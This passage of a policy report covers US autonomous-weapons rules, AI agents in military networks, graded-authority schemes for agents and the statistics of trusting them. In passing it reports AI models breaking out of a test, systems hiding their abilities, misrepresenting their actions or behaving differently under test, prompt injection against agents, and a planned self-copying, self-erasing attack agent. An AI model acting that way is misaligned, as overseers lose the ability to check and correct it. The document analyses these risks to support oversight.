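The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires developers to design both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 government paper that describes "appropriate" as a flexible term and says the right level of judgement differs between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. A separate Congressional Research Service note (2026) explains that a human must assess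 the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself. The captain who switches Aegis to automatic has therefore exercised "human judgment", which does not require a human in the loop.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before forces may use them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first approval and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Among other things, they have to verify that:

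- the weapon finishes its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise stops or asks the operator
- the design and the plan for using it take account of the risk to people and objects that are not targets
- engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways
- someone will monitor changes in its surroundings, data and use that could make it fail
- lawyers have reviewed it.

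A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or environment requires a new review if it goes beyond what the officials approved. This is stricter than the rule for ordinary military software, where adding a new model to an approved system typically requires no new authorisation.

Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, but they still need testing and legal review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised systems that defend crewed ships, bases or deployed drones by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles. The directive doesn't name Aegis, but the exemption for defending crewed vessels fits it well. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jamming a drone, are also exempt. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in an urgent military need, and Congress must now be told of any waiver.

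It is hard to judge how strict the review is in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through it. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons. Either the military had built nothing that needed the review, or it had kept the results secret.

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on 10 of the more than 300 AI projects that the Pentagon is building. Their uses include identifying targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the 10 officials said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would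 continuously monitor the system after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and the survey measured compliance with a 2021 memo, not with the directive. But the directive's second approval requires a monitoring plan, so projects whose officials don't know whether one exists are not close to getting that approval.

### Which agents fall outside the directive

The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system. Most AI agents on defence networks therefore fall outside it, including some that influence who gets killed:

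| Software | Does the directive cover it? | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| A drone's program that finds and attacks any tank of a given model | Yes | Yes |
| Automatic ship defence that the crew supervises | Yes | No |
| An agent that recommends targets to a headquarters | Probably not, unless it is part of a weapon system | No |
| An agent that chooses targets and sends armed drones to attack them | Disputed | Yes, if the directive covers it |
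| An agent that attacks an enemy's network | No | No |
| An agent that plans supply convoys | No | No |

In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, said it did not cover cyber systems because other policies already governed them and the department saw no need to add a requirement. That was reasonable when people directed each step of a cyber attack. But an agent that finds its own way through an enemy's network selects targets much as an autonomous drone does, and shutting down a power station can also kill people. The cyber rules do require senior approval for such an operation, but the official who approves it has not necessarily examined how the agent behaves, which is the purpose of the weapons review.

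Agents that recommend targets are harder to classify. The directive lists cueing and prioritising targets among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon, as long as the operator makes the final choice. But a headquarters program that sends a commander a ranked list of targets has no weapon attached, so its developers can reasonably argue that it isn't part of one.

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the directive should cover such software. According to the paper, officials still look for autonomy in the drone or the missile, although the program that commands the drones may soon choose what to strike and when. The paper would treat any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention as an autonomous weapon, even if it exists only as software.

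This would close the gap for an agent that dispatches drones by itself, but not for one that only makes recommendations, because a person still approves each attack. At one point the paper goes further and proposes including any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That might cover the convoy planner, which would overload three senior officials with reviews. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

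A modest update could require a lighter review for any agent that nominates targets, estimates civilian harm or matches weapons to targets. An error at any of these steps in the strike procedure can affect the attack itself, and there are few enough of these agents to list.

### The overdue revision

On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. By early December the Pentagon had announced no new version, and the latest public version was still the one from January 2023.

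The Pentagon may have issued a revision without publishing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. But it has to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change, so a revision would probably not stay secret for long. Even the newest plans for drone warfare don't settle the matter. A memo of 30 November sets deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to begin operating by October 2027. Under the memo, if Congress doesn't pass the necessary laws, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" (text obtained by Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

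### The 2026 targeting doctrine and Agent Network

The targeting doctrine sets out how American forces decide what to attack, including procedures like those in the warehouse example. The version approved in April 2026 is unclassified but not public. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report on it.

The doctrine's new chapter on the future describes current practice as "human in the loop" systems, in which a person initiates each action. It predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war and the rules of engagement, whatever tools they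 use.

The chapter is a forecast and doesn't by itself authorise an agent to start an attack. Still, moving from initiating strikes to monitoring them would change delegation, because a strike would go ahead if nobody acted, whereas now nothing happens. An officer who was asleep, overloaded or cut off from the network would in effect have approved it.

On 25 June, the day the doctrine became public knowledge, the Pentagon announced Agent Network. It will connect AI agents with users at the American commands for Europe, the Pacific and Latin America. MeriTalk reports that the agents will analyse operational data and recommend courses of action, starting with military decision-making and "predictive targeting". Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, notes persistent concerns about how the Pentagon will govern such agents.

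Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said Agent Network would keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". Another Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". That statement didn't mention Agent Network by name.

Whether it is true of Agent Network depends on what "select" means. The directive's glossary defines target selection as identifying an individual target or specific group of targets for engagement. An agent that goes through 10,000 buildings and offers a commander five to bomb has arguably done most of the selecting, even if the commander makes the final choice. The commander can reject all five, but can't easily discover that a building not on the list would have been a better target, or that the agent left out a reason to spare one that is. The Pentagon's statement seems to use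 a narrower meaning, in which whoever gives the final approval selects the target.

### Arguments for faster delegation

The case for giving machines more authority rests largely on speed. The Cipher Brief reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told senators in May that the directive "absolutely needs updating". An interceptor in space, one of his examples, would have no time to wait for permission from Washington because it would have to hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before the missile releases decoys.

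The directive already lets a weapon fire without further human approval once senior officials have approved its design and someone has activated it. An interceptor in space may not count as local defence, so it would probably need the senior review, but that review takes place long before any missile is in the air. The 90-second window is therefore little reason to shorten the review, though it is a good reason to delegate the decision to fire in advance, as captains do with Aegis.

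Staffing and jamming are better reasons to let drones act without an operator. CSIS reports that drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, and that a single small attack drone can need a team of three to six people. An enemy can also jam the link between a drone and its operator, which makes most drones useless unless they can continue alone. CSIS argues that Russia learns from every use of its autonomous drones while the United States deliberates. However, its paper is inconsistent about how far ahead Russia is, since CSIS describes Russia as fielding fully autonomous systems but also concludes that nobody has fielded true autonomy on the drone itself.

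Another argument is that slow approval also kills people, because it leaves soldiers without a defence that already works. In The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained that war was changing faster than "the process to support it". Two days earlier, he had signed a memo on equipment for shooting down or jamming drones, in which he told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, officials who reject a request must sign an explanation, and legal reviews should take no more than 10 days. The memo does not change the rules on when forces may use the equipment.

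Shortening the paperwork this way is sensible because it saves time without handing new decisions to a machine. But an official with a deadline may find it easier to approve a doubtful system than to explain a refusal.

Supporters also argue that machines could spare civilians. The US government holds that automatically identifying and tracking targets can make strikes more accurate. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could compare each target with public maps and alert a person to anything odd, such as a school. That use needs no delegation, because the software can only stop or question a strike.

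### Arguments against it

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected to the 90-day deadline in a letter to the Pentagon and asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops. He also warned that an adversary might cause an incident by manipulating a system that the military had fielded hastily. If the incident killed people in a country that hosts American forces, that country might close its bases or airspace to them. This worry is more concrete for agents than for Aegis, because an enemy can manipulate an agent through prompt injection, by putting text where the agent will read it.

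The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, makes a different objection. A user who can't predict or limit an autonomous weapon's effects can't reliably protect civilians. The law requires an attacker to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and a commander who doesn't know what the weapon will hit, or when, has little basis for doing so. This is a problem for an agent with a broad aim and several days to pursue it. Aegis mostly avoids the problem because it works close to the ship, for a short time, against fast-moving objects.

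Using the same model in many units adds to the risk. A colonel who misreads the rules of engagement affects only the strikes that he or she reviews, but the same error in a model may recur in every unit that uses it, too fast for anyone to notice a pattern.

On balance, the evidence supports advance delegation for narrow defensive tasks with measurable conditions. Forces have decades of experience with this kind of delegation, including some bad accidents. There is no comparable public record for agents that interpret an aim and choose targets on land. Officials who want to move faster have explained why it would be useful but have published little evidence that it would work.

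### British policy and the UN decision

Britain's standard for human control is about as flexible as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment", though its wording sounds stricter. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, quotes a 2024 British rulebook that requires "appropriate human oversight" and a wider policy paper in which "meaningful human control" comes through "context-appropriate human involvement".

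The British rulebook, Joint Service Publication 936, requires each major defence organisation to have a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. It applies to AI across defence, including software that is not a weapon, so it would cover an agent that recommends targets whether or not anyone calls the agent a weapon system. This broad scope doesn't guarantee a strict review, but it avoids the argument over definitions that may keep such an agent out of the American directive.

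Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Before the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, campaigners wanted countries to spend one year negotiating a binding agreement, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

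On 21 November the conference stopped short of that and gave government experts two years to develop an international "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations a month earlier. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and limits on all others.

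In the meantime, the existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. A new instrument may do little about AI agents at a headquarters, because the Geneva talks concern systems that select and engage targets without human intervention (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A government can argue that an agent is not such a system if a person approves every strike on its list, even if that person approves the whole list in a minute.

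## Graded authority for AI agents

Under graded authority, an AI agent's freedom to act depends on what is at stake in the action and how well the agent has performed so far. Several governments and researchers want to use this approach, which is similar to how armed forces treat officers. A colonel can approve more than a lieutenant, and an officer who misuses authority can lose it.

### Five levels of authority

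A simple ladder has five levels. For the air base agent, they might look like this when a program on a server keeps crashing:

| Level | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Read | Searches the logs and describes the crashes |
| Recommend | Suggests restarting the program |
| Act after approval | Prepares the restart and carries it out once the administrator agrees |
| Act unless vetoed | Announces the restart and goes ahead after five minutes if nobody objects |
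| Act and report | Restarts the program, then tells the administrator |

The upper levels come from a ten-point scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978 for remote-controlled undersea vehicles. The separate level for reading follows a 2000 paper by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, which distinguished gathering information from choosing and carrying out an action. Dykstra (2026) similarly writes in *Accountable partial understanding* that a security agent that can cut computers off from a network or cancel passwords carries a different risk from one that only recommends doing so.

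An agent limited to "act after approval" waits for a person's permission, which keeps a human in the loop. Under "act unless vetoed", the human is on the loop, and the agent goes ahead if they don't object. Under "act and report", the human can often only undo what the agent has already done.

At the top three levels of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the computer reports only if someone asks, then only if it decides to, and finally ignores people altogether. A defence network should exclude these levels, since nobody can correct an agent whose actions they don't know about.

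### Grading the action

An agent can be at different levels for different actions. Four questions help to decide which level fits:

- Reversibility: can someone undo the action, and how quickly?
- Reach: how many people and systems does it affect?
- Sensitivity: how secret is the information, or how important is the system?
- Legal effect: does it commit the government to something, affect a person's rights or touch somebody else's network?

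The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners advise classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A unit can divide impact into reach, sensitivity and legal effect, and check each separately.

The worst answer should set the level, because an average can hide a serious problem. Deleting one old log file affects few people but may be impossible to undo. A base might grade some common actions as follows:

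| Action | Main concern | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Restart a program on a quiet night | A short interruption | Act and report |
| Isolate a clerk's laptop | One person can't work | Act and report, if the evidence is strong |
| Isolate a logistics server | Several units lose their supply data | Act after approval |
| Delete old logs | Nobody can restore them | Act after approval |
| Order a spare part | It commits public money | Recommend |

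Reversing a command does not always undo its effects. An administrator can reconnect a logistics server in seconds, but can't recover the cargo space wasted on a flight that left half empty while the server was down.

### The Five Eyes advice

The Five Eyes agencies recommend starting an agent on clearly defined, low-risk tasks and widening its access and independence in phases. Operators should evaluate the agent continuously and use the results to decide whether to give it more or less freedom. When the agent is unsure, it should stop and ask a person.

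The agencies suggest matching approval requirements to the stakes. Several agents must agree on an action when the stakes are moderate, and a person must also approve it when they are high. Relying on agreement between agents is probably the weakest part of this advice, because agents running on the same model can make the same mistakes. A two-person rule works poorly with two such agents for the same reason.

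The agencies also want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. An agent shouldn't be able to change its own permissions or move from low-risk to riskier work by itself. Otherwise, an agent that misjudged an action as harmless would remove the check meant to catch that mistake.

After OpenAI models broke out of a test in July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated that autonomy should increase "only as confidence and assurance measures mature". Neither document specifies how many successful trials are needed or what error rate is acceptable, so each organisation has to decide how much evidence is enough. The omission is understandable in guidance meant for everyone from small firms to armies.

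### The Brazilian proposal

Researchers at Brazil's Aeronautics Institute of Technology propose fixing an agent's authority by the type of work it does. Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, describe a coordinating agent that splits a request into parts and passes them to specialised agents, each with its own limited tools and data. Their permissions depend on four types of use:

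| Use | What the agent may read | What it may do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Non-sensitive data on supplies, money and maintenance | Search fairly freely and write reports | The responsible officials |
| Strategic | Finished intelligence and high-level plans | Produce analyses and scenarios | Generals and the Ministry of Defence |
| Operational | Command data for a whole theatre of operations | Combine information and propose courses of action | The operational commander |
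| Tactical | Live sensor data from one unit or vehicle, where needed | Give immediate alerts and suggestions | A person, for anything that affects weapons |

The proposal requires human approval for any recommendation that would affect operational or weapon systems, and it rules out attacks by the agent itself. Even in cyber defence, where an agent might detect an attack and identify the address to block, it can only recommend the block.

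The scheme is easy to explain and follows the existing chain of command. A commander doesn't have to work out how much to trust each agent, because a tactical agent with a perfect record has the same permissions as a new one. The drawback is that an agent can't earn more freedom for harmless, repetitive work.

Type of use is also a rough guide to risk. Administrative agents have the most freedom to search, so they may be the most likely to produce secret information by combining harmless records.

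Braga and colleagues also warn that agents become less reliable on long tasks, because errors accumulate and agents lose track of earlier information. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, it completes a 10-step task without error about 90% of the time, but a 50-step task only about 61% of the time. They therefore recommend checks along the way and a limit on how long an agent may work unsupervised.

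The proposal is an academic concept, not Brazilian policy, and nobody has tested it. It suggests trying a prototype in a simulated exercise and measuring, among other things, how often people overrule the agent and how long approval takes. Those two figures would show whether the approval gate changes any decisions and how much delay it adds.

### Task Force Lexington

US Army Cyber Command gives its agents more freedom as they gain experience. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, a team of about 8 to 10 people, to build agents for jobs such as data engineer and host analyst. By August, 17 groups of agents were searching the military network every day, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* (2026).

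Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, has described roughly these steps:

1. The team builds an agent for one job and trains it to the standard that people in that job must meet.
2. The agent practises in a sandbox, a closed copy of a network where mistakes do no harm.
3. People check its work and retrain it when it makes a mistake.
4. The agent starts on the Army's real network with a beginner's permissions.
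5. As it improves, the command loosens its limits.

The team meets every day to discuss which risks a person should answer for and which an agent could. In August, Eubank said that people were responsible for all of them. In October he told a conference of the Association of the United States Army that "all work right now is safeguarded with a human in the loop", as MeriTalk reported. He also said that people checked the agents' work daily. A daily check comes after most of the day's actions, so either the agents only read and report between checks, or Eubank was using "in the loop" loosely.

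DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reported Eubank's statement that none of the agents had "strayed to this point". That is encouraging but hard to interpret, because he did not define straying or say how many actions the agents had taken. By then the task force had "mapped out" a whole Cyber Protection Team of agents, though the whole team may not have been working.

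Comparing a new agent to a new recruit is useful because it makes people start with narrow permissions. But a recruit who has handled 50 simple incidents well has usually also learned when to ask for help, and an agent with the same record may not have. Dykstra points out that people say "I don't know" and hedge in ways that colleagues learn to read, while AI systems sound about equally fluent whether or not they have good grounds for what they say.

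The same command also has a project that would give agents far more freedom. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) describes ECHOTRIBBLE, a planned tool for attacking enemy networks, which "must operate with minimal human oversight". Its agents would copy themselves to nearby devices, report back as little as possible and then erase themselves. At the start, operators could set what to attack and where. Nobody outside the project knows whether a working version exists.

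Limited reporting makes sense for a spying agent that has to stay hidden, but it removes the evidence Lexington's method depends on. Supervisors can't retrain or demote an agent without knowing what it did, so they need to set most of this kind of agent's limits before launch.

The three schemes differ in what determines an agent's authority:

| | Five Eyes advice | Brazilian proposal | Task Force Lexington |
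|---|---|---|---|
| What sets authority | The stakes and the agent's record | The type of work | The agent's job, training and record |
| Most freedom so far | Acting alone on low-risk tasks | Acting after approval | Daily searches that people check |
| How it grows | In phases, after evaluation | It stays fixed | The command loosens limits |
| What follows an error | Automatic restriction or rollback | Human review | Retraining |
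| Status | Non-binding advice | Untested concept | In use since April 2026 |

### Project Griffin

Project Griffin is the Army's attempt to let agents respond to attacks as well as detect them. It grew out of a wargame earlier in 2026 where executives from 14 technology companies discussed how to defend the Army against an enemy whose AI kept adapting its attacks. Eubank said to reporters afterwards that telling people to "patch faster" was unrealistic, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*.

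According to Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*, the Army has asked companies for a system that reads security alerts, separates real threats from false alarms and responds when an alert meets set thresholds. It might isolate a computer or block suspicious traffic, and it must record every action. It sends its commands through security tools that the Army already uses.

DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026) adds that the commands cover seven functions, from temporary firewall blocks to patching. Administrators must be able to set the confidence required for each level of response. They also need an undo function and a "master kill switch" that stops pending higher-level actions within seconds.

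The kill switch can only stop actions that are still waiting. If the agent isolates a server in half a second, the administrator has to rely on the undo function.

The Army received 108 submissions and chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for a $2.6 million pilot, according to The Vanguard USA and ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot*. It has not decided which responses the agents may carry out on their own. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said in August that agents would respond together with a human operator "or perhaps in the future even autonomously" (AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*). In October, Eubank was still asking whether humans are "ready to let the agent actually take action."

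Agents shouldn't have the same level of authority for all seven functions. A firewall block that expires after 10 minutes is a good candidate for "act and report", because it ends even if everyone forgets about it. A patch can break a program that a unit depends on, and removing the patch may not repair the program's data. Agents should therefore ask before patching important servers, at least until they have a long record of patching less important ones.

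Pugh and Eubank have also raised the idea of a "risk continuum", under which agents might need less human involvement in war than in peace. Waiting for a human does more harm when attacks arrive by the thousand. But an agent's peacetime record is least reliable in war, because a skilled enemy is trying to mislead the agent.

### The delegation envelope

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, offer a formula for deciding when an agent may act alone. They call the set of actions it may take by itself its "delegation envelope". In simplified notation, an action a is inside the envelope if:

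**P(σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)) ≥ α(R(a))**

The symbol ∧ means "and". P is the probability, given what the agent has seen so far, that all four of these conditions hold:

- σ(a): the action is what the task calls for.
- ε(a): the evidence is up to date and comes from permitted sources.
- π(a): the method follows the required procedure.
- ι(a): the agent has the authority to do it.

R(a) is the severity of action a, and α is the confidence required at that severity. The required confidence can't fall as severity rises. The agent acts if the probability is high enough, asks if the case is borderline, and otherwise hands the decision to a person or does nothing.

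Suppose a supply clerk's laptop starts contacting an internet address that hackers have used before, and an agent wants to isolate it. The base requires 80% confidence to isolate a laptop and 99% to isolate a server that several units share. The agent is 99% sure about the task, the method and its authority, but only 92% sure about the evidence. If these judgements are independent, its overall confidence is:

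**0.99 × 0.92 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.89**

The agent's 89% confidence is above the 80% required to isolate the laptop, so it does so and tells the duty officer. Ten minutes later, a logistics server contacts the same address. The agent is again 89% confident, but isolating the server requires 99%, so it has to ask first. Even perfect evidence would raise its confidence only to 97%.

A probability is a poor way to represent an agent's authority. A server shouldn't obey a command just because the agent is 97% likely to have permission. If software can look up the permission, it should do so as a separate check and refuse the command if the permission is missing. The probability can then cover what is uncertain, mainly whether the computer is infected.

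The formula also leaves open where the thresholds come from. One way to set them is to compare the cost of a false alarm with the cost of waiting. Let p be the probability that the computer is infected, F the cost of isolating a healthy computer, and D the extra damage if an infected one stays connected until a person answers. Acting at once has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and waiting has an expected cost of p × D. Acting is better when:

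**p > F ÷ (F + D)**

Suppose the clerk loses 8 working hours if a healthy laptop is isolated, while waiting adds 2 hours to the clean-up of an infected one. The threshold is 8 ÷ (8 + 2), or 80%. If the logistics server is wrongly isolated, several units might lose 990 working hours in total, while waiting might add 10 hours to the clean-up if it is infected. The threshold is then 990 ÷ (990 + 10), or 99%.

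Now suppose the hackers have begun to encrypt one server after another, and waiting would lose 9,000 hours. The threshold for isolating the logistics server drops to about 10%, although the action is just as severe. So α should depend on the harm from delay as well as on severity, which is the best argument for the Army's risk continuum.

Hackers could also exploit the emergency thresholds by faking the signs of a mass attack, so that the agents disconnect the Army's own logistics servers. A person should therefore decide when the thresholds apply, and the thresholds should expire after a few hours unless someone renews them. Griffin's requirement that administrators control the thresholds is a good start.

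Graded authority does not work if the agent's confidence is wrong. Dykstra notes that the confidence AI systems express is only weakly related to how reliable they are. An agent that scores its own confidence in effect decides whether it needs approval, which goes against the Five Eyes advice. A separate program could score the evidence instead, and testers could check whether about 90% of the alerts it scores at 90% turn out to be real.

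A program can detect most attacks even though most of its alerts are false. Pugh said that Panoptic Junction, the Army's AI monitoring platform, detects malicious activity with a success rate of roughly 90%. Suppose a program that detects 90% of attacks examines 100,000 events a day, 10 of which are attacks, and wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless events. It catches 9 attacks and raises about 100 false alarms, so only about 8% of its alerts are real. An agent that isolated a computer after every alert would mostly disconnect healthy ones.

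Armesto and Kolb have not tested their framework, and both are executives at a company that makes related software. For now, the framework is useful mainly because it requires a commander to write down the required confidence before an attack, when there is time to argue about it.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the base now wants to promote its agent from "act after approval" to "act and report" for laptops. An analyst judges whether each of the agent's proposals to isolate a laptop is right, and each judgement counts as a trial. The agent has made no errors in 300 trials.

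If its true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take the upper bound to be the rate at which such a run would have had only a 5% chance:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n**

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the 95% upper bound is therefore about 1%. The agent may be much better than that, but the trials can't show it. If agents like this one take 10,000 actions a day across the Army, a 1% error rate means 100 errors a day:

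| Clean trials | Upper bound on the error rate | Errors a day at that rate, with 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | About 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 every 10 days |

Princeton researchers told the US standards agency NIST that critical infrastructure needs agents with 99.9% to 99.999% reliability, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). The calculated number of failure-free trials needed to demonstrate this ranges from 3,000 for 99.9% to 300,000 for 99.999%. At two minutes each, an analyst would need 1,000 hours to check 30,000 trials.

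Whether 100 errors a day are acceptable depends on their consequences. If the agents sort maintenance requests into the wrong folder, staff can move them to the right one. If the agents isolate 100 healthy laptops, 100 people can't work. An Army with hundreds of thousands of computers might accept that during an attack but not every day.

Some agents will also pass by luck. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 clean trials, so if a command tests 100 such agents, about five will probably pass. GenAI.mil has more than 100,000 agents, so a command that promotes the best performers needs to test them again before trusting the result.

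The process can continue after one error. The error raises the upper bound on the agent's error rate to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, so the agent can still show a rate below 1% after roughly 475 trials. These bounds assume that analysts catch every error. If they miss half, the true upper bound after a run with no detected errors is twice as high.

### When a clean record misleads

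The calculation is valid only if future work resembles the trials. The easiest way to break this assumption is to count different actions together. If 290 of the 300 trials involved laptops and 10 involved servers, the record provides plenty of evidence about laptops but very little about servers, because ten clean trials allow an error rate of up to 26%. An agent should therefore earn promotion for one kind of action at a time. For rare and serious actions, such as isolating a logistics server, it may never collect enough trials outside a simulation.

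An agent's record also may not apply when conditions change. A headquarters under attack has different traffic from a quiet base in Georgia, and half its sensors may be down. More trials at the quiet base don't show how the agent would perform under attack. The command can give each promotion a scope, such as "laptops, at this base, in peacetime", and move the agent down a level when it leaves that scope. It can also have people try to fool the agent, although their success rate shows only how well the agent resists the attacks those people thought of.

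A test record covers only the model tested, so the 300 trials no longer apply once a supplier replaces that model. Retraining has the same effect on a smaller scale, so although Lexington's practice of correcting agents after mistakes is sensible, each correction weakens the evidence about them. One remedy is to have the new version only make recommendations while the old one keeps acting, and to compare the two on the same alerts. The Five Eyes agencies also advise keeping earlier versions so that operators can go back to one that worked.

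Eubank says the command has avoided the leading commercial models, partly because of their cost. This probably also lets the command decide for itself when a model changes.

A harder problem is that an agent may behave differently when it is being tested. The Five Eyes agencies warn about this and say that some AI systems have hidden their abilities or misrepresented their actions. If an agent can tell a test from real work, even 300,000 clean tests are weak evidence of what it will do afterwards.

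Trials on real work are better evidence than sandbox tests because they contain fewer clues that somebody is testing the agent. But having to wait for approval still signals to the agent that a person will review each proposal. After promotion, the command should therefore keep checking a random sample of actions without marking in advance which ones it will check. If analysts check 1% of 10,000 daily actions, they collect 3,000 trials in a month, enough to lower the upper bound on the error rate to 0.1% if they find no errors. Random checks can still miss an agent that misbehaves only once, at a critical moment.

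### Small steps that add up

An agent can do serious harm through many actions even if it makes no error on any single one. Suppose it may isolate one laptop without asking, and during a false alarm it isolates 200 in a minute. Each action is within its permission, but together they stop a headquarters from working, which nobody would have let the agent do in one step.

Armesto and Kolb state formally that a sequence can be forbidden even if every step in it is allowed. In their example, an organisation lets the same person write payment instructions and approve payments, but not both for the same payment. They add a condition for the whole sequence that covers the order of the steps, the total risk and who approved what.

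The simplest condition for the laptops is an hourly limit. The agent might isolate up to five laptops an hour in one unit and then need permission to isolate more. The limit has to cover all the agents together, because 20 agents with separate limits of five could disconnect 100 laptops. It also has to allow for emergencies, when isolating 200 laptops may be right, so an officer could raise it for an hour after seeing the total.

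Budgets work less well for steps that don't look alike. An agent could change a delivery date, reassign a truck and close a request, and together these might leave a unit without fuel. Software can count isolated laptops, but it can't easily detect the combined effect of three ordinary changes to a supply plan. A person who knows the plan would have to review it as a whole from time to time.

### Automatic demotion

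Since no promotion test is reliable enough by itself, a command needs a quick way to reverse a promotion. The Five Eyes agencies recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and trust scores that fall when it does. For the laptop agent, the software might move it back to "act after approval" when:

- someone changes its model, tools or instructions
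- it uses up its hourly budget
- random checks find more errors than the base allows
- it tries to do something outside its permissions
- its last batch of checked trials is more than three months old.

These rules should run in software that the agent can't change. People should keep control of promotion, because a wrong promotion can lead to the loss of a network, rather than just the delay that a wrong demotion usually causes.

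A rule that demotes an agent after a single error would often demote a good one. An agent with an error rate of 0.1%, which is good enough for laptops, still has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 300 checked actions. Such a strict rule may be acceptable for servers, where one error does more damage. For laptops, the base could wait for a second or third error.

An enemy could also exploit demotion by feeding agents strange data that triggers the rules, slowing the defence to human speed just before an attack. Demoting an agent one level at a time, and only for the kind of action that went wrong, limits this slowdown. For example, an agent that loses the right to isolate laptops can still block an address for 10 minutes.

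Demoting agents also requires people who can take over. If 10,000 actions a day need approval again and each approval takes a minute, the work requires about 21 analysts on eight-hour shifts. A command that reassigns its analysts once it trusts the agents will find it very hard to demote those agents.

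## Human approval as a limit

An agent that loses a level of authority goes back to asking a person before it acts. This makes the network safer only if the person would refuse a bad request. Suppose the air base agent asks the duty officer at two in the morning for permission to shut down the flight-planning server, and reports that nobody is using it. The officer's answer limits the agent only if the officer has:

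- time: a few minutes to look into the request, without 40 others waiting
- independent information: a way to find out who is using the server that doesn't go through the agent, such as phoning the squadron
- competence: knowledge of what the server does and what mistakes the agent tends to make
- freedom to refuse: confidence that saying no won't damage the officer's career, even if the agent turns out to be right.

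An officer who lacks any of these can still click "approve" or "refuse", but the answer will have little to do with whether the request is a good one.

### Automation bias

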